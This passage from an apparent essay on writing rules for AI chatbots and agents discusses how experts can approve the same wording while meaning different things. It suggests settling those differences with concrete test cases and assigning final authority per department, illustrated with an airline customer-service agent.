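Such disagreements are easy to miss while people discuss general wording. Feng and colleagues found that experts rarely challenged others in their group directly, perhaps out of politeness. Yet mental health experts disagreed about whether a chatbot should act like a therapist, and legal experts disagreed about whether it should suggest next steps to a user. In the study by Lam and colleagues, two experts each defined a concept called "bullying". One meant abuse intended to make a person feel bad, while the other meant anything that affects the user's mental health.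 They could have approved the same rule against bullying and expected different results.

Concrete cases can expose these differences, as they do when two models read a rule differently. Both departments might approve the sentence "customers may not get around the ban on changes" but give opposite verdicts on the ticket that a customer upgraded last month. Each owner should decide the cases alone before the group discusses them, so that politeness or rank doesn't influence the answers.

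Someone then has to make the final decision. Legal systems rank their rules; in the United States, for example, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. An airline could similarly give its revenue department authority over fare conditions and its legal department authority over legally required refunds. The collection of cases should record who decided each one, so that a later dispute goes to the right person. Until the departments settle the question, the agent can transfer affected customers to staff.
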